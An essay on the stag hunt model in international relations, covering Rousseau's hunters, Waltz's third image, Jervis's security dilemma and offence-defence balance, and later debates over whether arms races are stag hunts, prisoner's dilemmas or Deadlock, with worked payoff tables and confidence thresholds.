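# The Stag Hunt in International Relations: Waltz, Jervis and the Security Dilemma

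## Rousseau's hunters and Waltz's lesson from them, 1755 to 1959

The stag hunt is a model of cooperation between players who share an interest but cannot be sure of one another. All of them do best if everyone cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone does worst, so each cooperates only if confident enough that the others will too. The name comes from a passage in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes hunters who lose a deer because one of them chases a hare. Scholars of international relations use the model to explain why states that want peace may still arm and even fight. States exist in anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above them can enforce their agreements, so a government that disarms relies on its neighbours to do the same.

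The main rival model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would arm even if it were certain the other would not, because it wants the upper hand. If mistrust is the only problem, inspections and other ways of building confidence may be enough to end a race. But in a prisoner's dilemma, confidence only makes the other's restraint easier to exploit, so a treaty has to change what each side gains by cheating.

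The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz brought Rousseau's hunters into the study of war in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). The lesson he drew from them differs in several ways from what Rousseau wrote.

### The hunt in the Discourse on Inequality

In 1755 Rousseau, a philosopher from Geneva, published his Discourse on the Origin of Inequality, a conjectural history. He imagined human beings before society as solitary, peaceable animals and asked what could have turned them into the unequal and quarrelsome people of his own day. The hunt comes early in the second part, when people can make bows and set snares but do not yet have huts, property or much language. Each man has noticed that others behave much as he would and that everyone seeks his own well-being, so he can recognize the few occasions when a common interest makes it reasonable to count on others. On those occasions men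 form a loose association that binds nobody and lasts only as long as the task.

The hunt is Rousseau's example of such an association, and it takes up one sentence in the English translation that SparkNotes publishes as *The Second Part*. Every man saw that to take a deer he had to stay at his post. But if a hare came within reach of one of them, he "pursued it without scruple" and, once he had it, cared little that the others had lost their prey. Rousseau does not give the number of hunters, say whether they are starving, or compare the two meals. The man leaves because these people are "perfect strangers to foresight" and scarcely think about tomorrow, not because he doubts his companions.

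So in the original, the hunt fails because the hunters are short-sighted, not because they mistrust each other. Rousseau also uses the hunt to explain how men first formed a rough idea of joint undertakings and of the benefit in keeping to them, at least where that benefit was present and visible. Read this way, the hunters show that loose cooperation was possible quite early and easily broken.

### Five hungry men and three images

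Waltz wanted to know what causes war. While reading for an examination as a graduate student at Columbia University, he found that writers on international relations contradicted one another even though they seemed to be discussing the same thing. He sorted them by where each placed the main cause of war. He first called these places levels of analysis, but his wife persuaded him to call them images. In a 2001 preface, he explained that he preferred "images" because people who think in levels tend to pick whichever one they like, whereas an image is a picture of the world that leaves some things out to concentrate on others.

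In the first image, war comes from human nature and behaviour. The model is Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, who argued that men ought to cooperate out of self-interest but fight because passion displaces reason. The second image puts the cause inside the state. The English writer John Hobson, for instance, blamed capitalist states, in which a financial minority profited from imperialism while the nation as a whole paid for it, and he expected socialist states to keep the peace. The third image puts the cause in the anarchy of the system of states. Interests clash among states as they do everywhere, but no authority stands above states to settle their disputes. Waltz relied mainly on Rousseau for this image and used the stag hunt as his opening illustration.

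In Waltz's version, five men who can speak a little happen to meet when all of them are hungry. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each man's hunger, so they "agree" (the quotation marks are Waltz's) to trap one. But a hare would also satisfy any one of them, so when a hare comes within reach, one man grabs it and the stag escapes.

Waltz then adds reasoning that Rousseau's hunter never goes through. If the man acted from hunger, Waltz writes, he acted from passion. If he had reasoned, he would have seen that in the long run he needs everyone to learn from experience that cooperation pays. But he would also have seen that if he let the hare go, the next man might leave his post to chase it, and he would have been loyal for nothing. With this step Waltz turned an anecdote about short-sightedness into a model of mistrust. He concluded that even where all agree on the goal and have an equal interest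 in it, "one cannot rely on others". For the hunt to be safe, the men would have to define their interest identically, choose the same method, agree at once about every accident, and each be able to "rely completely on the steadfastness of purpose of all the others".

On this view, states are in the same position, and Rousseau's commentary on an eighteenth-century plan for perpetual peace supports this more directly than the hunt does. In the commentary, which Waltz quotes at length, Rousseau argued that a ruler with no guarantee of peace is anxious to start a war at the moment that suits him, since his neighbour would otherwise do the same. He concluded that many offensive wars are unjust precautions by people who want to keep what they have.

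Waltz calls anarchy a permissive cause of war. Wanting a million dollars does not make a man rob a bank, he argues, but if banks were easier to rob, such wants would lead to more robberies. Likewise, anarchy explains why wars keep happening, but to explain a particular war one has to look at the men and states involved. The hunters illustrate Waltz's statement that "in anarchy there is no automatic harmony". He admits at the end of the chapter on Rousseau that this does not obviously imply that war among independent states is inevitable.

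### The two games as tables

Game theorists later expressed the story as a table of payoffs. For example, two rival states may each have to decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to build a new class of missile. Holding back is cooperating (C) and building is defecting (D). Each state has four possible outcomes, CC, DC, CD and DD, written with its own move first, so DC means that it builds and the other state does not.

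Suppose each government most wants neither side to build missiles, because they are expensive and frightening. Its second choice is to build alone, since the advantage would not quite justify the expense and the alarm. Its third is an expensive stand-off in which both build, and its last is to face the other side's missiles with none of its own. This ranking, CC > DC > DD > CD, makes the game a stag hunt. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

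| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now change one thing. Each government would most like to have the missiles while the other has none. This swaps the top two places, giving DC > CC > DD > CD, which is a prisoner's dilemma. (The name comes from a story about two suspects. Each shortens his own sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept quiet.)

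| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The stag hunt has two equilibria. If neither state builds, a state that starts building drops from 4 to 3. If both build, a state that stops drops from 2 to 0. Both governments prefer the first equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, building is a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other state does (4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 2 rather than 0 if it builds). Mutual building is therefore the only equilibrium. The stag hunt has no dominant strategy, so a state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

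Waltz drew neither table, although he knew the early work on game theory and borrowed some of its terms. He applies the story to situations that fit both games. His reasoning about arms fits the stag hunt. If all states wanted only to survive, none would need forces, but once some seem to want more, the rest have to look to their defences. His tariff example fits the prisoner's dilemma. A country can raise its own welfare by taxing imports, and its partner does better by retaliating, but both end up poorer than under free trade. Waltz describes each country as trying to snatch the hare without losing the stag, which is impossible in a stag hunt because a hunter who takes the hare gives up the stag. A country that gains by taxing imports while its partner stays open would tax them even if it fully trusted its partner. The confusion is understandable in a book from 1959, but it means that Waltz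 uses "the logic of the stag hunt" for two different problems.

### How much confidence is enough

The tables also make it possible to say how much trust a stag hunt needs. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. A player who cooperates gets CC with probability p and CD otherwise. A player who defects gets DC with probability p and DD otherwise. Cooperating is the better bet when

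p × CC + (1 − p) × CD > p × DC + (1 − p) × DD.

Collecting terms, this becomes p × (CC − DC) > (1 − p) × (DD − CD). On the left is what a player gains by cooperating with someone who cooperates, and on the right what a player loses by cooperating with someone who does not, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the other's cooperation at which cooperating pays:

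p = (DD − CD) / ((CC − DC) + (DD − CD)).

With CC = 4, DC = 3, DD = 2 and CD = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back should hold back too. At 60% it should build missiles, even though it doesn't want them and suspects the rival only of being afraid. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the same formula gives 2 / (−1 + 2), or 2. No probability is that high, so confidence in the rival cannot make holding back the better choice.

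The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to about 22%. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye wrote that in a game played only once, changing the sizes of the payoffs without changing their order cannot, in theory, affect how likely cooperation is. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but it seems wrong for a stag hunt between players who are unsure of each other. At most, it seems true of which equilibria exist, but not of which one the players are likely to reach.

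Cooperation becomes much harder as the number of hunters grows. If one deserter is enough to lose the stag, a hunter in a party of five needs all four companions to stay. If he thinks each is 90% reliable, he would hunt with any one of them alone. But if the four waver independently, the chance that all of them stay is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. This is just under the 2/3 he needs, so he goes after the hare. With three companions the chance would have been 0.73, and he would have stayed. In a party of twenty, each man would have to be about 98% reliable.

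The other four hunters can do the same sum. If they have the same payoffs and the same doubts, they also leave, so the estimate that each was 90% reliable was far too high. This result depends on the four men choosing independently. If they would all stay or all leave together, depending, say, on whether there are any hares about that day, the chance that all four stay is still 90% and the fifth man stays with them.

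### What Waltz's hare does to the argument

In Waltz's text, a fifth of the stag satisfies a man's hunger, and so does a hare. Taken literally, this makes CC equal to DC. The first term in the denominator is then zero, so the threshold is (DD − CD) / (DD − CD), which is 1. A man with any doubt about the others would therefore take the hare, and even a man with no doubts would have no reason to prefer the stag.

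Waltz says that each hunter must be able to rely completely on the others. He is right about his own hunters, but partly because of the size of the hare. If a share of the stag is worth slightly more than the hare, 3.5 against 3, a hunter needs only 80% confidence in the others. If the share is worth 7 against 3, 33% is enough. The hunters have no ruler in any of these cases, so some of the pessimism that Waltz attributes to anarchy comes from the payoffs.

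The book contains a partial defence. Waltz says that the hunter's long-run interest lies in teaching everyone that cooperation works, so a successful hunt may be worth more than one dinner. That would raise CC above DC, but it would also lower the threshold, so complete reliance would no longer be necessary.

Anarchy still explains part of the problem. Suppose a chief took 2 points from anyone who left his post. Even with Waltz's filling hare (CC and DC both 3, DD 2, CD 0), a deserter would then get 1 if the others stayed and nothing if they left, while a loyal man would get 3 or nothing. Staying would never leave him worse off than deserting, so he would not have to trust anybody. Rousseau's own remedy for war was similar, a federation with the power to coerce its member states. Without such a power, a stag hunt always keeps its bad equilibrium, whatever the payoffs, but the absence of a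 ruler tells us very little about how easily players fall into it. This fits Waltz's conclusion that anarchy is a permissive cause of war better than it fits his stronger language about inevitable war.

### The dispute over Waltz's reading of Rousseau

Later writers changed the value of the hare. In Oye's version, the man who catches the rabbit eats lightly and the men who trap the stag eat well, so mutual cooperation (CC) clearly ranks above defecting while the others cooperate (DC). This is now the standard stag hunt. It is more hopeful than Waltz's version, which Oye says was meant to illustrate how infeasible it is to realise mutual interests under anarchy. Rousseau never compares the meals, so the standard version has little basis in his text.

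Karman (2018), in *International Anarchy Revisited*, argues that Waltz misinterpreted some of Rousseau's texts, and that the third image and the constant state of war among states are inconsistent with Rousseau's philosophy. She explicitly leaves aside whether Waltz's thesis is valid, so a reader could accept all of her criticism and still think that anarchy causes mistrust.

*Misreading in IR theory and ideology critique* raises a more damaging objection to the model, that Waltz derived his notion of the state as a single acting unit from a questionable interpretation of Rousseau. The tables above need such a unit because they assign one set of payoffs to each state. Yet Waltz quotes Rousseau saying that kings live to extend their rule, abroad and at home, and that their ministers need wars to make themselves indispensable. Such rulers may well rank DC above CC, or prefer war to any peace,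 whatever their subjects want. In that case the second image determines which game the states are playing before anarchy has any effect.

Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, defends Waltz, whose later work largely founded neorealism, the school that explains state behaviour by the structure of the international system. Michael Williams, another theorist of international relations, had objected that the hunt happens at an immature stage of humanity and so cannot support a theory about states. Clarkson answers that the Discourse describes things getting steadily worse after that stage, and that the hunt is only one example of a tendency that other passages show better. In those passages, Rousseau's people are harmless until floods and earthquakes push them together. The trouble comes from a change in their situation rather than from their nature, which is roughly what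 Waltz took from the book.

This is persuasive as a reading of Rousseau, but it gives less support to Waltz's use of the stag hunt. Even if Waltz was right about Rousseau, he may have chosen the wrong passage to illustrate the point. Clarkson also argues that anarchy alone does not produce competition for security, because people must first become conscious of time and so able to worry about what others will do tomorrow. Rousseau's hunters hardly think of tomorrow, so by Clarkson's own account they cannot yet feel the kind of fear that Waltz used them to illustrate.

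In a 2024 article that Clarkson lists among the work on Rousseau that Waltz inspired, the political scientist Mark Salter compares the stag hunt with hunts of the same period in the eastern Arctic. An Inuit hunter could take a ringed seal of about 55 kilograms alone. A walrus can weigh a tonne and kill its pursuers, and hunting one on the ice floes took a boat with six to eight men. A man who left for a seal endangered the whole crew. He could not bring the seal home either, because a taboo kept walrus meat apart from other food. In extreme cases the camp might banish a man who broke its rules, which in that climate probably meant death. Salter concludes that scarcity without a sovereign does not necessarily make people act only for themselves.

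The danger and the customs push DC far below CC, so a crew needs little confidence to hold together. But this may not be anarchy in Waltz's sense. The hunters had no government, but their camp could punish a deserter, and states have no council of neighbours with that kind of power over them. The case is good evidence that payoffs matter as much as the lack of a ruler, but it is weaker evidence about states.

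All these readings treat the stag as something good, but the political scientist Harrison Wagner does not, according to Lees (2022) in *Of Stag Hunts and secret societies*. People who want to conquer or exploit others also have to act together, and each fears that the rest will drop out. A planned attack by several states can therefore be a stag hunt in which the stag is another state, and mistrust among the attackers protects it. Anything that helps some states rely on each other may make war between groups of states more likely. Waltz's chapter on the balance of power already describes states combining to gain an advantage and others combining to cancel it.

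## Jervis and the security dilemma, 1978

Waltz used the stag hunt to explain why cooperation among states fails. Nearly twenty years later, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to work out when cooperation succeeds. If anarchy is as dangerous as it looks, he asked, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that anarchy is constant but its effects vary a great deal.

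Jervis's hunter prefers stag to rabbit, whereas Waltz's hungry man is indifferent between them. Trapping the stag stands for general disarmament (CC). Chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts stands for keeping a high level of arms while others disarm (DC). Everyone chasing rabbits stands for an arms competition with a high risk of war (DD), and staying at one's post while others chase rabbits stands for being disarmed among armed states (CD).

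Jervis suggests that a hunter may give up his own first choice because he doubts whether a companion understands the situation, can control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or trusts the rest of the party. Only the lack of self-control comes from Rousseau. If the hunter voices any of these doubts, the others expect him to leave and become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him a better reason to go.

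To show that officials rank outcomes in this way, Jervis quotes a British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson, written in March 1903, about building railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice.

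Jervis points out in the same footnote that Nicholson strongly biased the analysis by leaving out the case in which neither side builds. The omission also makes the memorandum poor evidence for a stag hunt, because the three outcomes Nicholson did compare have the same order, DC > DD > CD, in a prisoner's dilemma. To tell the two games apart, one would need to know whether Britain preferred having the only railway to having no railways.

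### What states face and hunters do not

Even when all states prefer the same outcome, Jervis sees three difficulties that the hunters do not face. One is that intentions change. A government that supports the existing order today cannot bind its successors, or even itself, to keep supporting it. A state that disarms therefore depends on its neighbours' future governments as well as their present ones, whereas a hunter needs his companions to stay only for an afternoon.

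States also often try to protect what they have by controlling land or resources beyond their borders. Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to secure wartime supplies. Expansion of this kind tends to lead to more expansion. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

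The last difficulty is the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbors, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Before 1914 the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own fleet held German trade and colonies hostage.

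The political scientist John Herz had already named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), where he described groups that live alongside one another without any higher unity. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar concept at the same time, and according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) he saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser credits Herz with identifying the concept but not with developing it very far. Jervis mainly added an account of what makes the dilemma more or less severe.

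### Lowering the threshold

Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when CC or CD improves, when DC or DD gets worse, or when each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. He gives only the order of the preferences, but the payoffs from the missile example (CC = 4, DC = 3, DD = 2, CD = 0) can show how much each change matters. Those payoffs put the confidence threshold at 2/3. The table shows what a government gains or loses by holding back instead of building.

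| Change in payoff | Gain if the rival cooperates | Loss if the rival defects | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| CD rises from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| CC rises from 4 to 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| DD falls from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| DC falls from 3 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.57 |

A government that is 60% confident in its rival would build under the original payoffs, but any one of these changes would be enough to make it hold back. (DC falls by only half a point because a full point would make building alone no better than a stand-off.)

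Jervis thinks the harm from being exploited (CD) drives the security dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so waiting that long might put it in grave danger. The Austrian statesman Metternich therefore claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of other countries, which British leaders rejected.

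Jervis also applies this reasoning to Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where a white minority then held power. A proposed "safety net" would have guaranteed a fair price for the property of whites who left. Jervis argues that this would make whites more likely to stay, since nobody would have to sell early for fear of being last. He calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but he also assumes that all of them are willing to stay if most of the others do, which makes it a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each settler would want to leave even if he were sure the rest would stay, and insurance against being last would not remove that motive.

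Jervis illustrates the gains from cooperation (CC) with another railway. Ethiopia wanted a guarantee that the French Territory of Afars and Issas (now Djibouti) would not join a hostile alliance once it became independent. A spokesman for the Territory replied that the railway between them was already the best guarantee possible, because the Territory could not do without its revenue. Jervis expects trade to be a weaker guarantee for large and diverse economies. The United States, for example, was Japan's most important trading partner before the two went to war. A valuable relationship can also be used for blackmail, as when de Gaulle got his way in the Common Market by threatening to break it up.

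A more destructive breakdown (DD) should also encourage restraint. Jervis attributes the relative peace after the Napoleonic Wars largely to memories of what those wars had done at home. Liberals feared that large armies would lead to despotism, and conservatives feared that war would lead to revolution. Jervis adds that if DD becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. This holds for states that start in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, if DD becomes worse than CD, each state does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the prospect of a more terrible war would lead both to cooperate.

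The gains from exploitation (DC) are smaller when a state cannot achieve anything useful with a military advantage, or when using it harms the state later. After 1871 Bismarck wanted the other powers to help him preserve the new order in Europe, but his earlier aggression had left many of them unwilling to trust him.

### Inspection and small steps

A state can also try to change its rival's expectations directly. When Khrushchev indicated in 1962 that he was willing to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he stressed in a letter to Kennedy that Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United States, so the Americans had no reason to strike first. But a government planning an attack could have written the same letter.

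Inspection provides better evidence. Jervis concedes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee what the other side will want later, but it relieves immediate worries and warns of coming dangers. The warning probably matters as much as the relief, because a state that discovers cheating early can respond before it falls far behind. Inspection therefore makes CD less harmful and gives each side more reason to expect cooperation. Jervis recommends it when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.

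He also suggests splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, an idea he takes from Thomas Schelling. Suppose two states agree to give up their missiles in ten equal stages, each worth a tenth of the payoffs above, and both return to building permanently as soon as either cheats. A state that keeps its word in the first stage while its rival cheats ends up with 1.8, only 0.2 less than if neither had cooperated. If both keep their word to the end, each gets 4, while a state that cheats in the first stage against a cooperating rival gets 2.1. The threshold for taking the first step is therefore 0.2 / (1.9 + 0.2), or just under 10%, compared with 67% for doing everything at once.

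This calculation assumes that each side notices cheating straight away, so small steps depend on inspection. It also assumes that no single stage is decisive, which is less plausible if one side could use a brief advantage to launch a surprise attack.

### Offence, defence and four worlds

Jervis says that none of these measures addresses the central problem, because one state's arms still make its neighbours less safe. In the second half of the article, he looks for conditions under which they would not. He asks whether the offence or the defence has the advantage, and whether defensive weapons and policies differ from offensive ones.

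The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on cost. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence, a build-up of 100 calls for a response of 50, then 25, and the arms race dies down. If it takes $1.20, the responses grow to 120, then 144. It also depends on whether striking first with existing forces brings an advantage, which matters most in a crisis.

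Bismarck's quick victories, won with fairly small losses, had convinced European leaders that the offence had the advantage. In 1914 each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. Trenches and machine guns then proved them wrong, and Jervis writes that if they had known, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The navies, by contrast, each prepared to defend themselves at the start of the war, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbour.

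If defensive arms look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Peaceful states can recognize each other, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to acquire offensive weapons before it attacks. A state can then reassure others by going without offensive weapons, because a state with hostile aims would have to give up too much to do the same. This is easiest for a status quo state, meaning one that would rather have every state keep to the existing order than gain at another's expense.

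The naval agreements of 1922 tried to create such a situation in the Pacific. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could still have taken the Philippines but could not have gone much further, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases.

Combining the two variables gives Jervis four worlds.

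| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look the same** | Doubly dangerous: roughly Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Security dilemma, but states may find compatible policies: most periods of history |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible: a hypothetical world of missile submarines and very effective weapons against them | Doubly stable: Europe in the 1900s, if its leaders had understood their technology |

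Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual meanings of offence and defence. Neither superpower could defend its cities, but each could retaliate and destroy an attacker, which Jervis treats as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Land-based missiles could hit either cities or the other side's missiles, so it was hard to infer a state's intentions from them. Submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many submarine missiles as it wanted without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

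Jervis places Europe before the First World War in both his worst world and his best, doubly stable one. He explains this by arguing that leaders acted on mistaken beliefs about technology. But he also writes that for most of the period between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive forces in Europe. Correcting the generals' view of machine guns would therefore not be enough to put the 1900s in the doubly stable world.

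### Can anyone classify the weapons or measure the balance?

Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive from defensive weapons. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis himself gives examples that are hard to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would change their policies because they would realize that France could not enter German territory. The forts protected Germany, but they also made it easier for Germany to attack other countries.

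Jervis replies that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons can be useful without being sharp. Fixed guns and fortifications cannot occupy foreign territory, while heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are especially useful to an attacker. He admits that a peaceful state may still want offensive arms if defence is too expensive, if it must recover lost territory, or if it has promised to attack on behalf of an ally. Glaser adds that the threat of a counter-offensive may help deter an attack. These exceptions make a state's choice of weapons a considerably weaker signal of its intentions, since many of the states that most need to show that they are peaceful also have allies to protect.

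Sean Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, summarizes the critics' further complaint that the offense-defense balance is unclear and can't be measured. Glaser, working with Chaim Kaufmann, responded by defining it as how much an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, compared with what the defender spends. Military planners already make such estimates when they compare armies. This definition makes the concept clearer, but 1914 suggests that planners can get the estimate badly wrong, and a theory of how states behave has to use the estimate they believed. Glaser also cites a 1995 paper by James Fearon, who argued that the frequency of war over broad historical periods runs counter to the theory's predictions.

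*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager et al., 2024) challenges the claim that a greater offensive advantage is always worse. It argues that states are worst off when the offence has an intermediate advantage, because they then need expensive forces to deter attacks, and any wars are large, long and destructive. With a very large offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. Jervis also expected such wars to be quick and cheap, but he thought this would tempt states to start them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Jervis was asking when peaceful states can cooperate, while Trager's group measures how well off states are overall.

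### Frightened neighbours and real aggressors

The dilemma is more dangerous when leaders do not understand it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. A government that reasons this way assumes its peaceful intentions are obvious, so it treats any objection to its arms as proof that the objector is aggressive.

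But Jervis warns that a state alert to the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake. British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. Their conciliatory policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but with Hitler in power, Jervis writes, it "helped destroy Europe".

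Glaser found a gap in Jervis's account of how frightened states come to see each other as aggressors. Jervis had said that states often cannot tell a rival's motives from its forces and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that a rational government should not change its opinion without new information. Drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, he argued that a build-up does provide information if the rival thinks the builder may already have felt safe. A state that feels safe has no defensive reason to build, so the rival becomes somewhat more suspicious, even if the builder acted out of fear.

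He also distinguishes a state's greed, its wish to expand for reasons other than security, from its fear. He thinks unilateral concessions to a greedy state that feels secure are always a mistake. If the state is both greedy and afraid, restraint may still help, because the benefit of calming its fear can outweigh the military advantage it gains. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser applies the distinction to China and Russia. Deterrence is the standard prescription for a greedy rival, but the United States has to consider the security dilemma when a rival is insecure.

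Fear of a greedy rival can also change which game a state is playing. A state that wants only security may decide it must expand to weaken such a rival, and Glaser says it then has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that a player's payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is, and he accepts that a better version would need a game with several periods. If the basic point is right, though, two states that would be content with the status quo could end up with prisoner's dilemma preferences because each wrongly believes the other is greedy.

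## Cooperation under Anarchy and the dispute over which game an arms race is, 1983 to 1993

Waltz and Jervis both started from states that share an interest and asked when anarchy stops them from realising it. Harrison Wagner thought this starting point was usually wrong. Scholars had used the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma to argue that much conflict comes from anarchy rather than from aggressive governments. Wagner (1983) replied in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the two games are usually inadequate models of that problem, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences that writers attribute to it.

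Oye turned the warning into a rule of thumb in his introduction to *Cooperation under Anarchy*, a collection of essays published as a journal symposium in October 1985 and as a book the next year. Just as medical students learn to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats, he wrote, anyone who sees conflict should "think Deadlock" before puzzling over why states failed to realise a common interest. Deadlock is a game in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If Washington and Moscow both prefer an arms race to arms control, for example, they have nothing to negotiate about.

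### Four games and one arms race

The table compares Deadlock with the other games, using the choice between building missiles and holding back.

| Game | One state's ranking | Sure the rival holds back, it | Sure the rival builds, it | Prefers mutual restraint to a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | CC > DC > DD > CD | holds back | builds | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | DC > CC > DD > CD | builds | builds | yes |
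| Deadlock (one version) | DC > DD > CC > CD | builds | builds | no |
| Chicken | DC > CC > CD > DD | builds | holds back | yes |

An observer who sees only that two states are arming cannot tell which of the top three games they are playing. George Downs and David Rocke (1987) point out in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing its arms alone (DD > CD). Half of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes meet that condition. Chicken does not, because its players would rather disarm alone than keep racing.

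So "think Deadlock" is sensible advice about which explanation to check first, but it isn't evidence that a given race is a Deadlock. Better evidence would be how a government responds to a treaty it believes the other side will keep. A state in a Deadlock would refuse even if inspection were perfect, whereas a state in a prisoner's dilemma would accept if the treaty removed the gain from cheating. This is hard to observe because governments make offers they expect the other side to reject. A signed treaty rules out Deadlock only for the weapons it covers, which neither side may have much wanted.

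Wagner also objected to the table of payoffs, which has each state choose once without seeing the other's choice. According to Charles Lipson's summary in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), Wagner argued that cooperation can arise in a single play of a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma if the players must make an indefinite sequence of moves. Missiles, for example, take years to build. If each government can watch the other's factories and respond before the first missile is ready, neither can expect to be the only one with missiles for long. Each is then in effect choosing between a race and no race, and a state with prisoner's dilemma preferences would choose no race.

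Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an essay in Oye's collection, thought that this "seems more like defining away the problem than solving it". They argued that if a state can respond within a week, one should model the race as a new game every week. The two positions are closer than they sound, because on either account a state can safely show restraint only if it sees its rival's moves and responds to them quickly.

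### Payoffs, the future and the number of players

Oye argues that cooperation depends on the payoffs, the prospect of further dealings (the "shadow of the future") and the number of players. He expects more cooperation in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma because a hunter's only reason to defect is fear that the others will. A player in a prisoner's dilemma may also defect in the hope of exploiting the other player.

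Oye's claim that only the ranking of outcomes matters in a single play fails for the stag hunt, as the confidence threshold shows. Oye was not alone in underestimating the game. O'Neill reported in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990) that political scientists saw its importance before game theorists did. Most game theorists had never heard the name, or dismissed the game as trivial because one equilibrium is best for both players. Some began to take it seriously after John Harsanyi, Reinhard Selten and Robert Aumann argued in the late 1980s that players might not keep to that equilibrium.

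Oye also noted that when a state follows Jervis's advice and reduces its own gain from exploitation (DC), it may leave itself more exposed (CD). A government that stations troops on an ally's frontier makes the ally less afraid of abandonment, but now has to worry that the ally will exploit it. In the missile example, taking half a point off DC lowers the threshold from 67% to 57%, but losing a full point from CD would cancel that fall. The state would then need as much confidence as before, though its rival may feel safer.

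The prospect of further dealings encourages cooperation in both games, because a state that defects now makes others less likely to cooperate later. The effect is much weaker when one round can change all the later ones. Oye contrasts military budgets, which governments set repeatedly under similar conditions, with a surprise attack when the offence has the advantage, which is close to a single play. Cooperation is therefore harder in the stag hunt of a crisis, where each side may strike because it fears the other is about to, than in the stag hunt of an arms race.

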